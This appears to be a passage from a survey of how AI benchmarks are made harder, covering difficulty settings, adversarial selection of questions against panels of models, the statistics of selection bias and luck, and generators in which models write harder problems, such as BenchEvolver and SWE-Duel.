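The main objection to difficulty settings is that they can make a problem longer without changing the method needed to solve it, as when a list to be sorted grows from four numbers to 50. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) built generators to study this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. Their settings make a task more tedious for a person without requiring any new idea, yet models' scores fell sharply as the settings were raised.

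| Task | Change in the setting | o1 | R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count six words in a text | Longer paragraphs | 100% → 95% | 95% → 35% | 75% → 30% |
| Evaluate a logical formula | Depth 4 → 12 | 100% → 35% | 100% → 35% | 75% → 17% |
| Plan a trip on a map of 20 cities | Visit 5 → 8 cities | 100% → 75% | 55% → 5% | 6% → 0% |

The samples were small, usually 20 problems per setting, but most of these drops are too large to be due to chance. The logic task has four answer choices, so 35% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

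Small errors add up over a long solution. If a model carries out each step correctly with probability $q$ and never repairs a mistake, it gets all $T$ steps right with probability $q^T$. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with 8 disks (255 moves), 36% with 10 disks (1,023 moves) and only 2% with 12 disks (4,095 moves). This drop looks like a collapse on a graph even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

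A maintainer can use the same formula in reverse to estimate a model's accuracy per step, which is roughly $S^{1/T}$ if the model solves a share $S$ of problems that take $T$ steps. If this accuracy stays the same as the difficulty setting rises, the setting is only adding length. If it falls, the individual steps are getting harder or the model is handling long text less reliably. A test of long, careful work is still useful because many real tasks require it, but the maintainer should say that this is what the test measures.

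Automatic generation can accidentally produce problems that are tedious rather than hard. In one of SCALER's contest problems, the solver may reverse the signs of a stretch at the beginning of a list of numbers and a stretch at the end to make the total as large as possible. The generator code that Xu and colleagues print for it draws only positive numbers, so the best choice is to reverse nothing and the task becomes adding up the list. The list has four numbers at level 5 and 87 at level 17. The code also can't draw more than 99 numbers, although the top five levels call for between 112 and 318. The printed code may be a simplified version of what they ran, but neither of their automatic checks was designed to catch a problem that no longer requires the intended reasoning.

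The best-known dispute over difficulty settings began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They enlarged four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, until R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to zero. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Yang and colleagues had seen the same pattern on NPPC. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

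Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Malek and colleagues say the reply began as a joke, but they consider some of its criticisms legitimate. The clearest criticism is about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs, each made up of an actor and their agent, share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the Apple test included such cases and counted them as failures.

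Lawsen also pointed to the limit on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks needs some 82,000 tokens, and the Apple researchers allowed 64,000. But most models failed before nine disks, where a full list of moves would take only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen attributes this to models cutting long answers short before they reach the limit. In someone else's rerun of the test, one model did write that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long", but that can't show how often this happened. The impossible puzzles don't explain all the failures either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

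*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per configuration. For the Tower of Hanoi, each request asked for only a few moves, so answer length was no longer a problem. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Length limits therefore weren't the only cause of the failures, but the experiment doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because one bad move in any request still spoils the solution.

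The River Crossing tests used only solvable puzzles, and the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without separating an actor from their agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings but hardly any thought. With three seats, no such routine works, and the model has to search among a few permitted moves. A difficulty setting that reduced the number of workable routes would test planning better than one that added passengers.

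How hard a problem is for a model depends on its familiarity as well as its size. Malek and colleagues changed a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. o1 solved 87% of the originals but only 60% of the trivial versions, often because it repeated reasoning from the original. In a subset of 64 puzzles, its score on the trivial versions rose from 50% to 59% when the researchers also changed the setting and vocabulary. Scores from a generator whose problems resemble famous puzzles may therefore depend partly on memorization.

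Code tools matter more than any of this. Lawsen asked four models from 2025 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result is easy to believe, because a few lines of code solve the puzzle for any number of disks. The same is true of sorting, multiplying and counting words. Current models routinely write much longer programs, so a higher setting on such a task adds little except computing time for a model that can run code. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues don't let the model run code during training.

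Yang and colleagues chose NP-complete problems partly because no known algorithm solves all of them quickly, which should keep them hard even for models that can run code. This holds only for large problems. A 3SAT problem with 20 variables has about a million possible assignments, and an ordinary computer can try them all in seconds. Existing solvers can handle many much larger problems. Each problem also has to fit in the model's prompt, which limits how high the difficulty can be set. Many NPPC problems that a model can't solve in text would therefore be easy for the same model with a solver.

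The maintainer therefore has to decide whether to allow code, and has to publish that decision with the scores. Without code, these tests mostly measure whether a model can carry out a long procedure accurately. With code, they measure whether it recognizes the problem and writes or finds the right program, so the difficulty setting needs to make the right program harder to identify, for instance by adding constraints that rule out the standard algorithm.

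## Selecting problems that current models fail

A difficulty setting makes problems harder only in ways that the programmer thought of. A maintainer can instead try many different problems on a set of current models, called the target panel, and keep the ones those models fail. This works in any subject where people can write questions with checkable answers. But the test then depends on which models are on the panel, and it includes problems that those models failed only by bad luck.

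### The first adversarial tests

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid workers to write questions about short passages while a model tried to answer them. The worker marked the right answer in the passage, the model gave its own, and a program compared the words in the two answers. If they overlapped too much, the worker had to try again. Otherwise the question went forward for checking.

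"Beat the AI" (Bartolo et al., 2020) had crowdworkers write reading comprehension questions that a model would answer incorrectly. It used three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions against each for about $27,000 in total. Workers beat BiDAF 59% of the time and RoBERTa 44% of the time. The questions that beat stronger models were also somewhat harder for people.

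Questions chosen because a weak model fails them don't stay hard for long. BiDAF failed every question in the set chosen this way against it, but RoBERTa answered 58% of them exactly right, close to the 63% that people managed.

Adversarial NLI, which Nie and colleagues published in 2020, collected examples in three successive rounds. Its task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Workers wrote examples to fool a model, then tried to fool a new model trained on those examples. A year later, Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, a platform for collecting such examples continuously.

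Researchers also asked whether models learn anything general from such questions. After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 22 out of 100 for word overlap on the questions written against it. Training instead on 10,000 questions that BiDAF had failed raised this to 40, and training on questions that RoBERTa itself had failed raised it to 41. A developer can therefore prepare a model for an adversarial test with older adversarial questions. On ordinary questions, though, RoBERTa's score fell from 83 to 80 after training on the BiDAF set and to 72 after training on its own. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites similarly mixed results from other researchers. Training on adversarial questions helped on other adversarial tests and hurt on unrelated ones, although many successive rounds gave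 better results.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks, stopped being useful when the best models passed 90%. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced every task with a harder one meant to test a similar skill. They tried each new task on two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini model trained to reason at length, and made it harder or started again until both scored below 70%.

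One of the old tasks was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not True) or False". Kazemi and colleagues first made the expressions much longer, but accuracy stayed high. They read the model's answers and found that it was writing a line of Python to evaluate the expression, so the length hardly mattered. They then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate. Another task is to sort words by an alphabet with two letters swapped.

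Some of the added difficulty comes instead from length. The new problems are about six times as long as the old ones, and one model's answers to them were about seven times as long. Some models scored below chance on certain tasks because they kept generating text without giving a final answer. Part of the test therefore measures whether a model can complete a long solution, as with the enlarged puzzles in the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*.

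The tasks were also hard for models outside the panel. OpenAI's o3-mini scored above 70% on five of the 23 tasks, according to the published scores (Kazemi and colleagues count four), and R1 did so on three.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Kazemi and colleagues selected whole tasks, while Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) selected individual questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote these questions, which cover over a hundred subjects. A $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

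Humanity's Last Exam required question writers to test each question on a panel of models before submitting it. They tested questions with images on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions on those four plus o1-mini and o1-preview. If the answer was a number or short phrase, every model had to fail. If the question was multiple choice, one model could be right, since it might have guessed.

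Writers made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the panel of models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and the organizers and a smaller group of reviewers chose the final 2,500. This second review was partly meant to catch questions that were hard for the wrong reasons, such as large calculations that a calculator could do, but it let in questions that depend on very specialized knowledge. One published question is how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. A model may reason well and still fail it because it doesn't know the anatomy.

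### How the panel affects the ranking

Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. A maintainer tests A and keeps the 300 questions it fails. On the new test, A scores 0%, while B gets 210 of the 300 questions right and scores 70%. If the maintainer had tested B instead, the scores would be reversed. The two models are equally good, so their ranking depends only on which one was used to select the questions.

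If A and B know exactly the same questions, both score 0% on the new test. Real models fall somewhere in between. If $\phi$ is the correlation between the two models' results on the original questions, B's score on the new test is

$$0.7\,(1-\phi).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, for example, B scores 35%. Selection can even rank a worse model above a better one. If A answers 80% of the questions correctly and B only 60%, again independently, then A scores 0% and B scores 60% on the questions that A fails.

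Phang and colleagues tested how much this matters by using each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy questions out of four existing language tests. Stronger filtering models left harder questions, but the models' ranking changed depending on which one did the filtering. Almost every model fell several places when ranked on questions that another copy of it had filtered, and none rose.

Some of the reshuffling was noise. On one inference test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give 33%, so a few questions could change a model's rank. But the model used for filtering consistently lost places, which noise doesn't explain. Adversarial NLI had the same problem. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two rounds that workers had written to fool it, while most other models scored about at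 chance.

The bias can also affect other models from the same company as a panel model. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had linguists write sentences in 30 languages for models to judge as grammatical or not. A sentence qualified if it fooled at least two of five panel models. To measure the bias, they rescored every model on the sentences that qualified without counting a given company's panel model. On a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect judgment gives 1, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to other companies' models, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. These gains are large, since the best score on the test was only 0.36. The relative scores of Google's and OpenAI's models, which led the ranking, barely changed.

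xAI's panel model was Grok 4.1 Fast, but selection had also lowered the scores of Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, which were never on the panel. This is a reason to doubt the hope of Kazemi and colleagues that the unfairness in their own test will disappear once newer versions of the panel models come out. New versions may share the old ones' weaknesses.

The first results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that the models on the panel failed many of the same questions as other models. These are the scores on the text questions.

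| Model | On the panel? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4% |

If the failures had been independent, Grok 2 would have had no more trouble with the selected questions than with the rejected ones. It scored about as low as the panel, so most of the questions were hard for ordinary models in general. The table is less reliable for close comparisons. R1's lead over o1 is within the margin of error, and o1 was at a disadvantage because it was on the panel. o3-mini's lead is too large to be due to chance, but selection may account for some of it.

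### Problems that models fail by chance

Even a panel model can do better on the finished test than it did during selection. Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 problems half the time. In one run it fails about 500 of them, and the maintainer keeps only those, so the model's score on them in that run is 0%. If the unchanged model tries them again, it will score about 50%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time, because they were partly due to luck.

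Bartolo and colleagues collected three sets of questions, one for each of their three models, containing only questions that the model had failed. They then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The retrained models correctly answered between 11% and 20% of the questions that the originals had failed.

Phan and colleagues give the same explanation for the scores above zero on Humanity's Last Exam. Guessing also contributed, since 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options. But guessing one in five of these correctly would add less than five points, so o1 probably also solved some questions that it had failed the first time. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

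Writers can make the problem worse by rewording a question until it is accepted. If each of four panel models independently solves a question half the time, all four will fail it in 6% of runs. A writer who tries ten rewordings that make the question no harder then has a 48% chance of getting it accepted.

Luck matters less in BIG-Bench Extra Hard because its makers judged whole tasks, most of which have 200 questions. A score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of only about three points.

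### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to reduce the effect of luck is to require a model to fail each problem several times. The table assumes that the model's success rates on the candidate problems are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and that the maintainer wants a test of 500 problems. The maintainer stops testing a problem as soon as the model solves it.

| Failures required in a row | Model's score on the next run | Candidate problems needed | Runs needed |
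|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 17% | 2,500 | 5,200 |
| 8 | 10% | 4,500 | 12,200 |
| 16 | 6% | 8,500 | 28,700 |

Running models on short questions takes little compute, but people have to write every candidate problem. Filtering the candidates also removes many of the occasionally solved problems that reinforcement learning makes easy first. Whatever the selection rule, the maintainer should run the panel of models on the finished test again and compare later models with that second score. Otherwise, an improvement from 0% to 33% may be due entirely to luck.

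Removing the panel's bias requires a more varied set of models, since repeated attempts by one model don't remove it. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a panel of nine models, with no more than three from any one family. This takes considerable computation, because running nine models 40 times on each of 500 items adds up to 180,000 runs for every category of question.

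The rule for combining the panel's results matters as much as the panel's size. If five models each answer 70% of questions correctly and their failures are independent, all five will fail only 0.24% of the questions, so a 500-question test would need about 200,000 candidates. Real failures overlap, so the actual number would be smaller, but requiring every model to fail a question still eliminates most candidates. It also raises the share of wrong answer keys among the questions that remain.

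A milder rule keeps questions that at least two of the five models fail, as in *M-GATE*. In the same example, this keeps 47% of the questions. Each panel model then scores about 52% on the test, while an equally good model outside the panel scores 70%. The bias falls from 70 points to 18, but the test is much easier. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, similarly kept questions that at most two of four models solved. This left 1,013 of 2,200 candidates for people to review, of which only 147 had been failed by all four models.

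Another remedy is to leave the panel out of the ranking, in line with Phang and colleagues' advice not to measure a test's difficulty with the models used to select its problems. But if the panel consists of the best models, the ranking omits those that readers most want to compare. Burkert and colleagues avoided this by choosing a panel of capable models that were not their companies' best. They still publish the panel's scores, with a warning.

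A weaker panel may fail to remove questions that are easy for a stronger model. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found a similar problem with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. To remove questions whose answers a model could guess from the options alone, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options in eight random orders, without the question, and dropped the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, given only the options, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected from chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 52%. Removing guessable questions is different from selecting difficult ones, but a maintainer should expect the same risk and test a sample of the chosen questions on a stronger model before publishing.

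Maintainers can also include questions that they chose without looking at any model's results. If A and B score 0% and 70% on the selected questions but both score 70% on the unselected ones, the gap comes from the selection. Maintainers have to report the two scores separately, because in a combined test with equal numbers of each kind, A would still trail B by 35% to 70%. This requires a second set of questions, which may be too easy for the best models. The second set also has to be large, because with 500 unselected questions the comparison in this example reliably detects only gaps of about eight points or more.

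The rescoring in *M-GATE* is an easier check because it needs no new questions. The maintainer only has to record which panel models failed each question, then rerank the models on the questions that would have qualified without a given company's model. If a model's position changes a lot, its original rank depended partly on which models were on the panel.

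## Having models write the harder problems

Keeping only the problems that models fail means discarding many candidates, and paying specialists to write candidates, as for Humanity's Last Exam, is slow and expensive. A language model can write one for a few dollars. But the writer of a problem must also supply a correct answer, and if a model can only do that for problems it can solve, its problems will be too easy for models as good as itself.

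### Changing the solution first

*BenchEvolver* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Tsinghua University, describes a program that turns old programming problems into harder ones. It starts from a problem that current models nearly always solve, the seed, and a correct program for it, the reference solution. Each round then has five steps:

1. A language model rewrites the reference solution so that it computes something harder, for which the old algorithm is no longer enough.
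2. The model writes a problem statement that describes what the new solution does, and a program that generates test inputs. Running the new solution on those inputs gives the expected outputs.
3. Working only from the statement, the model writes a slow brute-force solver and separately works out the sample outputs. If these disagree with each other or with the new solution, the model gets three attempts to repair the problem before the program drops it.
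4. Two target models attempt the problem four times each. The program keeps it only if they fail more often than on the seed, and only if a model acting as judge finds that the difficulty doesn't come from vague wording or contrived special cases.
5. The program records what it tried, why problems were rejected and what mistakes the target models made. The next round uses this record and starts from the latest accepted problem. A second record, shared by all seeds, discourages the program from using the same idea everywhere.

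In one of the seeds, the solver gets a list of numbers and a permitted range for each position, and has to count the lists that stay within the ranges and have the same differences between neighbours as the original. Every such list is the original with the same number $d$ added to each entry. Each position allows an unbroken range of values for $d$, so the solver only has to find where these ranges overlap. The harder version keeps the list the same length but replaces differences with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. This can leave gaps in the permitted values. If $x$ XOR 2 has to be 1 or 2, then $x$ can be 3 or 0 but not 1 or 2. Finding where ranges overlap no longer works, so the solver has to reason about the individual bits.

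The more obvious approach is to write the problem statement first. The model then has to solve its own problem, and any mistake it makes goes into the answer key. *BenchEvolver* compared the two approaches on 65 seed problems from LiveCodeBench, with GPT-5.4 mini writing the problems.

| Method | Seeds that gave at least one accepted problem | Accepted problems judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Statement first | 29 | 79.3% |
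| Full method without the memory | 37 | 86.2% |
| Full method | 45 | 97.7% |

The full method succeeded on 45 seeds, compared with 29 when the statement was written first, a difference too large to be chance. The memory accounted for eight extra seeds, a gain that could be due to chance. When a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote problems for target models that were also stronger, it produced accepted problems for 23 of 30 seeds, and 96.7% of those problems were judged valid.

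Claude Opus 4.7 judged validity, so these percentages rest on one model's assessment of another model's work. The researchers also asked six expert competition programmers to review 100 groups of problems, without telling them which problem in each group was the seed. The reviewers' median difficulty estimate rose from 1125 for the seeds to 2100 for the new problems, on the rating scale of the contest site Codeforces, so the new problems are harder for people as well. Their average clarity score also rose, from 4.45 to 4.83 out of 5, so confusing wording doesn't explain the added difficulty.

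The method depends on an independent check that is easy to run. *BenchEvolver* also applied it to SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, where a brute-force solver is rarely possible. Instead, the model tries to solve each problem from the statement alone, and the problem passes if the best of three attempts satisfies at least half of the tests. This catches statements that leave out something essential, but it can't show that the science is right.

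### Whether the new problems separate the models

For its main test, *BenchEvolver* took 43 hard LiveCodeBench problems that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could already mostly solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned them into 55 harder problems aimed at the same two models. Eight models attempted both sets, averaging 87.0% on the original problems and 45.7% on the new ones.

| Model | Seeds | Harder versions | Fall in points |
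|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1% | 62.3% | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 56.8% | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 49.7% | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 50.5% | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.7% | 23.2% | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.0% | 43.2% | 38.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.7% | 21.7% | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 74.4% | 58.6% | 15.8 |

The researchers chose seeds that the two target models solved and kept new problems that the same two models failed, which could have exaggerated the fall in scores. But the target models' scores fell by 42 points on average and the other six models' by 41, so bias specific to the target models explains little of the fall.

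*BenchEvolver* also claims that the harder problems restore a clear separation between strong models, but this is true only of the field as a whole. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 23 points to 41, while the gap between the first and fifth shrank slightly, from 13.4 points to 12.6. Scores near the middle of the range are also noisier than scores near the top. The saturation index, which rises as the top five become harder to tell apart, went from 0.49 to 0.78.

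That index has its faults, but ordinary standard errors give the same result. The gap between the first and fifth models fell from 2.2 standard errors to 1.3 on the new problems, and five equally good models would rarely show a gap above 2.7. These figures assume one attempt per problem. Each model had four, which makes the scores more precise, but even if this halved the variance, the gap on the new problems would be only 1.9 standard errors. With one attempt per problem, it would take about 220 problems of this kind to establish that the first model is better than the fifth.

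The harder set does leave room for improvement. The best model could gain only three more points on the seed problems but can gain 38 on the new ones, so a much better model could now score clearly higher. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the test moved from saturation towards stagnation, where the leading models' scores are too close to rank but well below the maximum.

The order of the models also changed, with Qwen3.7-Max moving from last on the seeds to second on the harder versions. Its second place could be luck, because its lead over fifth-placed GPT-5.4 is less than one standard error. Luck is a less convincing explanation for why its score fell so little. Qwen's absence from the target panel doesn't explain the small drop either, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also absent and fell the most. On a separate set made from medium problems, Qwen lost 31 points, about as much as the other models.

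The test conditions may have contributed. Each call had a ten-minute limit, and *BenchEvolver* doesn't explain how it scored calls that ran out of time, so a slow model may have lost points on problems it could solve. The GPT models also ran at medium reasoning effort, while DeepSeek ran at high. A maintainer who sees such a jump should rerun the model with a longer limit before concluding that the new problems measure something different.

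The published benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, has 64 of the new problems and 27 difficult originals. People reviewed the new ones for correctness and quality. The researchers then kept only problems solved in 5% to 75% of the eight models' combined attempts. Scores range from 27.5% to 62.6%, and the gap between the first and fifth models is 2.1 standard errors, again too small to tell them apart.

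This last filter used results from the same eight models that the benchmark ranks. It treats the eight alike, but it removes problems on which they did well, partly by luck, so a ninth model as capable as GPT-5.5 would probably score higher than GPT-5.5. The lower limit of 5% removes broken problems, but also some sound ones that only a future model could solve. For a benchmark meant to last, problems below the limit are worth keeping in a separate set until someone has checked them.

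### Training on problems of the same kind

The same program can also produce training problems. In *BenchEvolver*, the small open model gpt-oss-20b wrote harder versions of 404 older LiveCodeBench problems that it had solved in all five attempts. The program kept only new problems that the model solved in some attempts but not all, which left 586. The researchers then trained copies of gpt-oss-20b with GRPO on different sets of problems.

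| Training problems | LiveCodeBench, hard (80 problems) | LiveCodeBench Pro, easy (96 problems) | Harder problems written by Gemini 3 Flash (35 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| 880 originals | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| 586 harder versions | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

Training on the harder versions led to higher scores than training on the originals on all three tests, even though there were fewer harder versions. The advantages are small, at most about three problems, and come from only two runs per training set. The researchers also reported the highest test score each set reached during training, which inflates all the trained scores.

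The last column matters most to a maintainer. Training gpt-oss-20b on problems it wrote for itself seems to have helped it with problems that a different model wrote by the same method. If that holds up in larger experiments, a developer could prepare for a benchmark written this way without seeing any of its questions, as with a published problem generator.

### Models that write problems for each other

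Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Duel*, let the competing models set the problems for one another. Each task is a proposed change to a real open-source program. One agent, the author, adds a feature and hides a bug in it. Another agent, the solver, reviews the change without being told that there is a bug. The author works in three sessions, and each begins without any memory of the previous one:

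- In the feature session, the author adds a feature and writes a description and tests for it. The program's existing tests and the new ones must all pass.
- In the bug session, the author hides a bug in the feature and writes secret tests for it. The visible tests must still pass, and the secret tests must pass on the clean version and fail on the altered one.
- In the self-repair session, the author receives exactly what a solver will receive, again with no mention of a bug. The task enters the competition only if the author's corrected version passes every test, including the secret ones.

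In one task, the author added a function that returns the value stored under a given name, or creates one if nothing is stored there. The function treated "None" as meaning that nothing was stored. But "None" can itself be a stored value, and in that case the function wrongly overwrote it with a new value. The solver can't win by deleting the new function, because the tests for the feature would then fail.

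The tournament had 11 participants, each a model combined with a harness, and used 15 programs in five programming languages. Each participant had to supply one task per program and had up to five attempts to write each task. Ten participants all played each other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro joined later for five matches. The 50 matches had 30 turns each, for a total of 1,500. In 281 turns, the author had failed to produce an acceptable task, so the solver won automatically. Solvers won 85.1% of the 1,219 contested turns that remained.

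Minn and colleagues ranked the participants with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength $\beta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}.$$

This is the Rasch model with the opponent's strength in place of the question's difficulty. GPT-5.5 with the harness Codex CLI came first with a strength of 2.82, and Claude Opus 4.8 with the simple harness mini-swe-agent came second with 2.46. These strengths imply that GPT-5.5 would win 59% of matches between the two. No two neighbours in the ranking were distinguishable at 95% confidence, and GPT-5.5's true place could be anywhere from first to fifth.

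The combined ranking also doesn't show the large differences between how well participants write tasks and how well they solve them. The table below shows the contested turns for six of the participants, all using mini-swe-agent unless the table lists another harness.

| Participant | Turns won as solver | Turns won as author | Tasks supplied, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex CLI) | 98.3% | 13.1% | 13 |
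| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.9% | 18.5% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.7% | 27.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 83.9% | 7.3% | 15 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 75.6% | 14.3% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8% | 4.2% | 10 |

The best solver was not the best author, and as an author the same Claude model won almost four times as often with one harness as with the other. With so few tasks, a single task can also account for most of an author's wins. Nine of Nemotron's ten wins came from one task, in which the description of the feature contradicted its visible tests. Eight of the nine losing solvers had examined the faulty condition, and several reported it as a minor mistake in the documentation. Minn and colleagues count it as a genuine bug, but the task was hard because solvers had to decide which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

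The whole tournament cost $2,109 in model usage fees. Writing and checking the tasks took $828 of this, or about $6 for each of the 134 accepted tasks. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $243. At these prices a maintainer can afford a new set of tasks for every generation of models, so leaked tasks do little harm.

### Do better authors write harder tasks?

The arena can keep pace with models only if its tasks get harder as the models writing them improve. To test whether they do, Minn and colleagues had three successive versions of GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, write tasks for the same programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each task once and failed 1 of the 12 from GLM-5.1, none of the 13 from GLM-5.2 and 6 of the 14 from GLM-5.3.

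A test for a rising trend gives a one-sided p-value of 0.015, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. But it comes entirely from the newest version, and three versions of one model are weak evidence for a general rule. A small tournament among the three also suggests a rise. GLM-5.3's tasks beat its predecessors in 11 of 28 turns, while the two older versions' tasks won 3 of 50.

The main tournament gives this less support. GPT-5.5 was by far the best solver, but its tasks were easier than those written by Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several others. A model that is good at finding bugs can use harder ones in its tasks, but it also has to think of them.

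### How self-repair limits the difficulty

The self-repair session keeps out both unsolvable tasks and most tasks that are hard for their own author. If the author can find its own hidden bug with probability $p$, the task passes with probability $p$, so a bug it would find nine times in ten is nine times as likely to get through as one it would find one time in ten. This is the reverse of adversarial selection, which favors problems that models fail to solve.

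Suppose a model writes candidate tasks that are spread evenly, from bugs it never finds to bugs it always finds. It would solve half of the candidates, but two thirds of the accepted tasks. Minn and colleagues found a higher rate when they repeated the self-repair session three times for each of 44 accepted tasks. The authoring models succeeded in 121 of 132 runs, or 92%.

A solver that is as good as the author, and good at the same things, should therefore win about 92% of the time. The tasks can show that a solver is worse than the author or has different weaknesses, but a better solver can raise that rate by only about eight percentage points. GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI lost only two of its 120 contested turns as a solver. A leader must fail at least six times before a better model can be shown to be better, so these tasks were already too easy to show that another model is better than GPT-5.5.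 Harder tasks would have to come from an author that finds bugs at least as well as GPT-5.5 and is better at hiding them.

Minn and colleagues recognize that the arena could saturate as models get closer in ability. In the short term, they suggest using larger programs, which have more places to hide a bug. In the long term, they suggest giving the checking session extra information, such as the fact that a bug exists or its type. An author could then hide bugs that it wouldn't have found unaided.

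### Where the correct answer comes from

*MorphoBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the difficulty of questions without changing their answers, so the question's author never has to solve a harder problem. The team collected about 1,300 questions from olympiads, existing benchmarks and their own generators, and experts reviewed each question in at least two rounds. A program then finds the key steps in a model's reasoning and adds helpful or misleading hints about them. All seven models tested did worse with the misleading hints. GPT-5, for example, scored 52% with helpful hints, 45% on the original questions and 38% with misleading hints.

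The drop shows that the misleading hints work, but the underlying problem is no harder. A model that scores well has solved the original problem and ignored bad advice, which is a useful skill but different from solving harder problems. Wang and colleagues also generated puzzles about the inside of a closed electrical circuit and used a simulator to compute the answers. More terminals were supposed to make the puzzles harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 76% at the first level to 13% or less at the highest levels, but o3 scored 48% at the first level and 58% at the eighth. Wang and colleagues suspect that o3 was using tools, which would make the number of terminals matter less.

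*CoDA-Bench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes its answers from people's work on Kaggle, a website for data analysts that hosts many notebooks containing both an analysis and its results. The researchers picked numerical results, reran the code to confirm them, and had a model write questions with those results as the answers. A model then revised each question while a random sample of other models tried to solve it. If they succeeded too often, the revising model studied their solutions and made the question harder. If they mostly failed, it checked for ambiguous wording or missing information before accepting the question as hard. Of 1,395 candidates, 1,153 survived this stage and 1,009 passed a final review by people.

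The best agent solved 61.1% of the finished tasks. Much of the difficulty comes from having to find the right data among an average of 980 files, rather than from the revised questions. On a subset of the hardest tasks, GPT-5.5's score rose from 44.5% to 68.9% when Zhang and colleagues told it which files to use. Human notebooks make the answers more trustworthy, but they limit the questions to analyses that somebody has already done.

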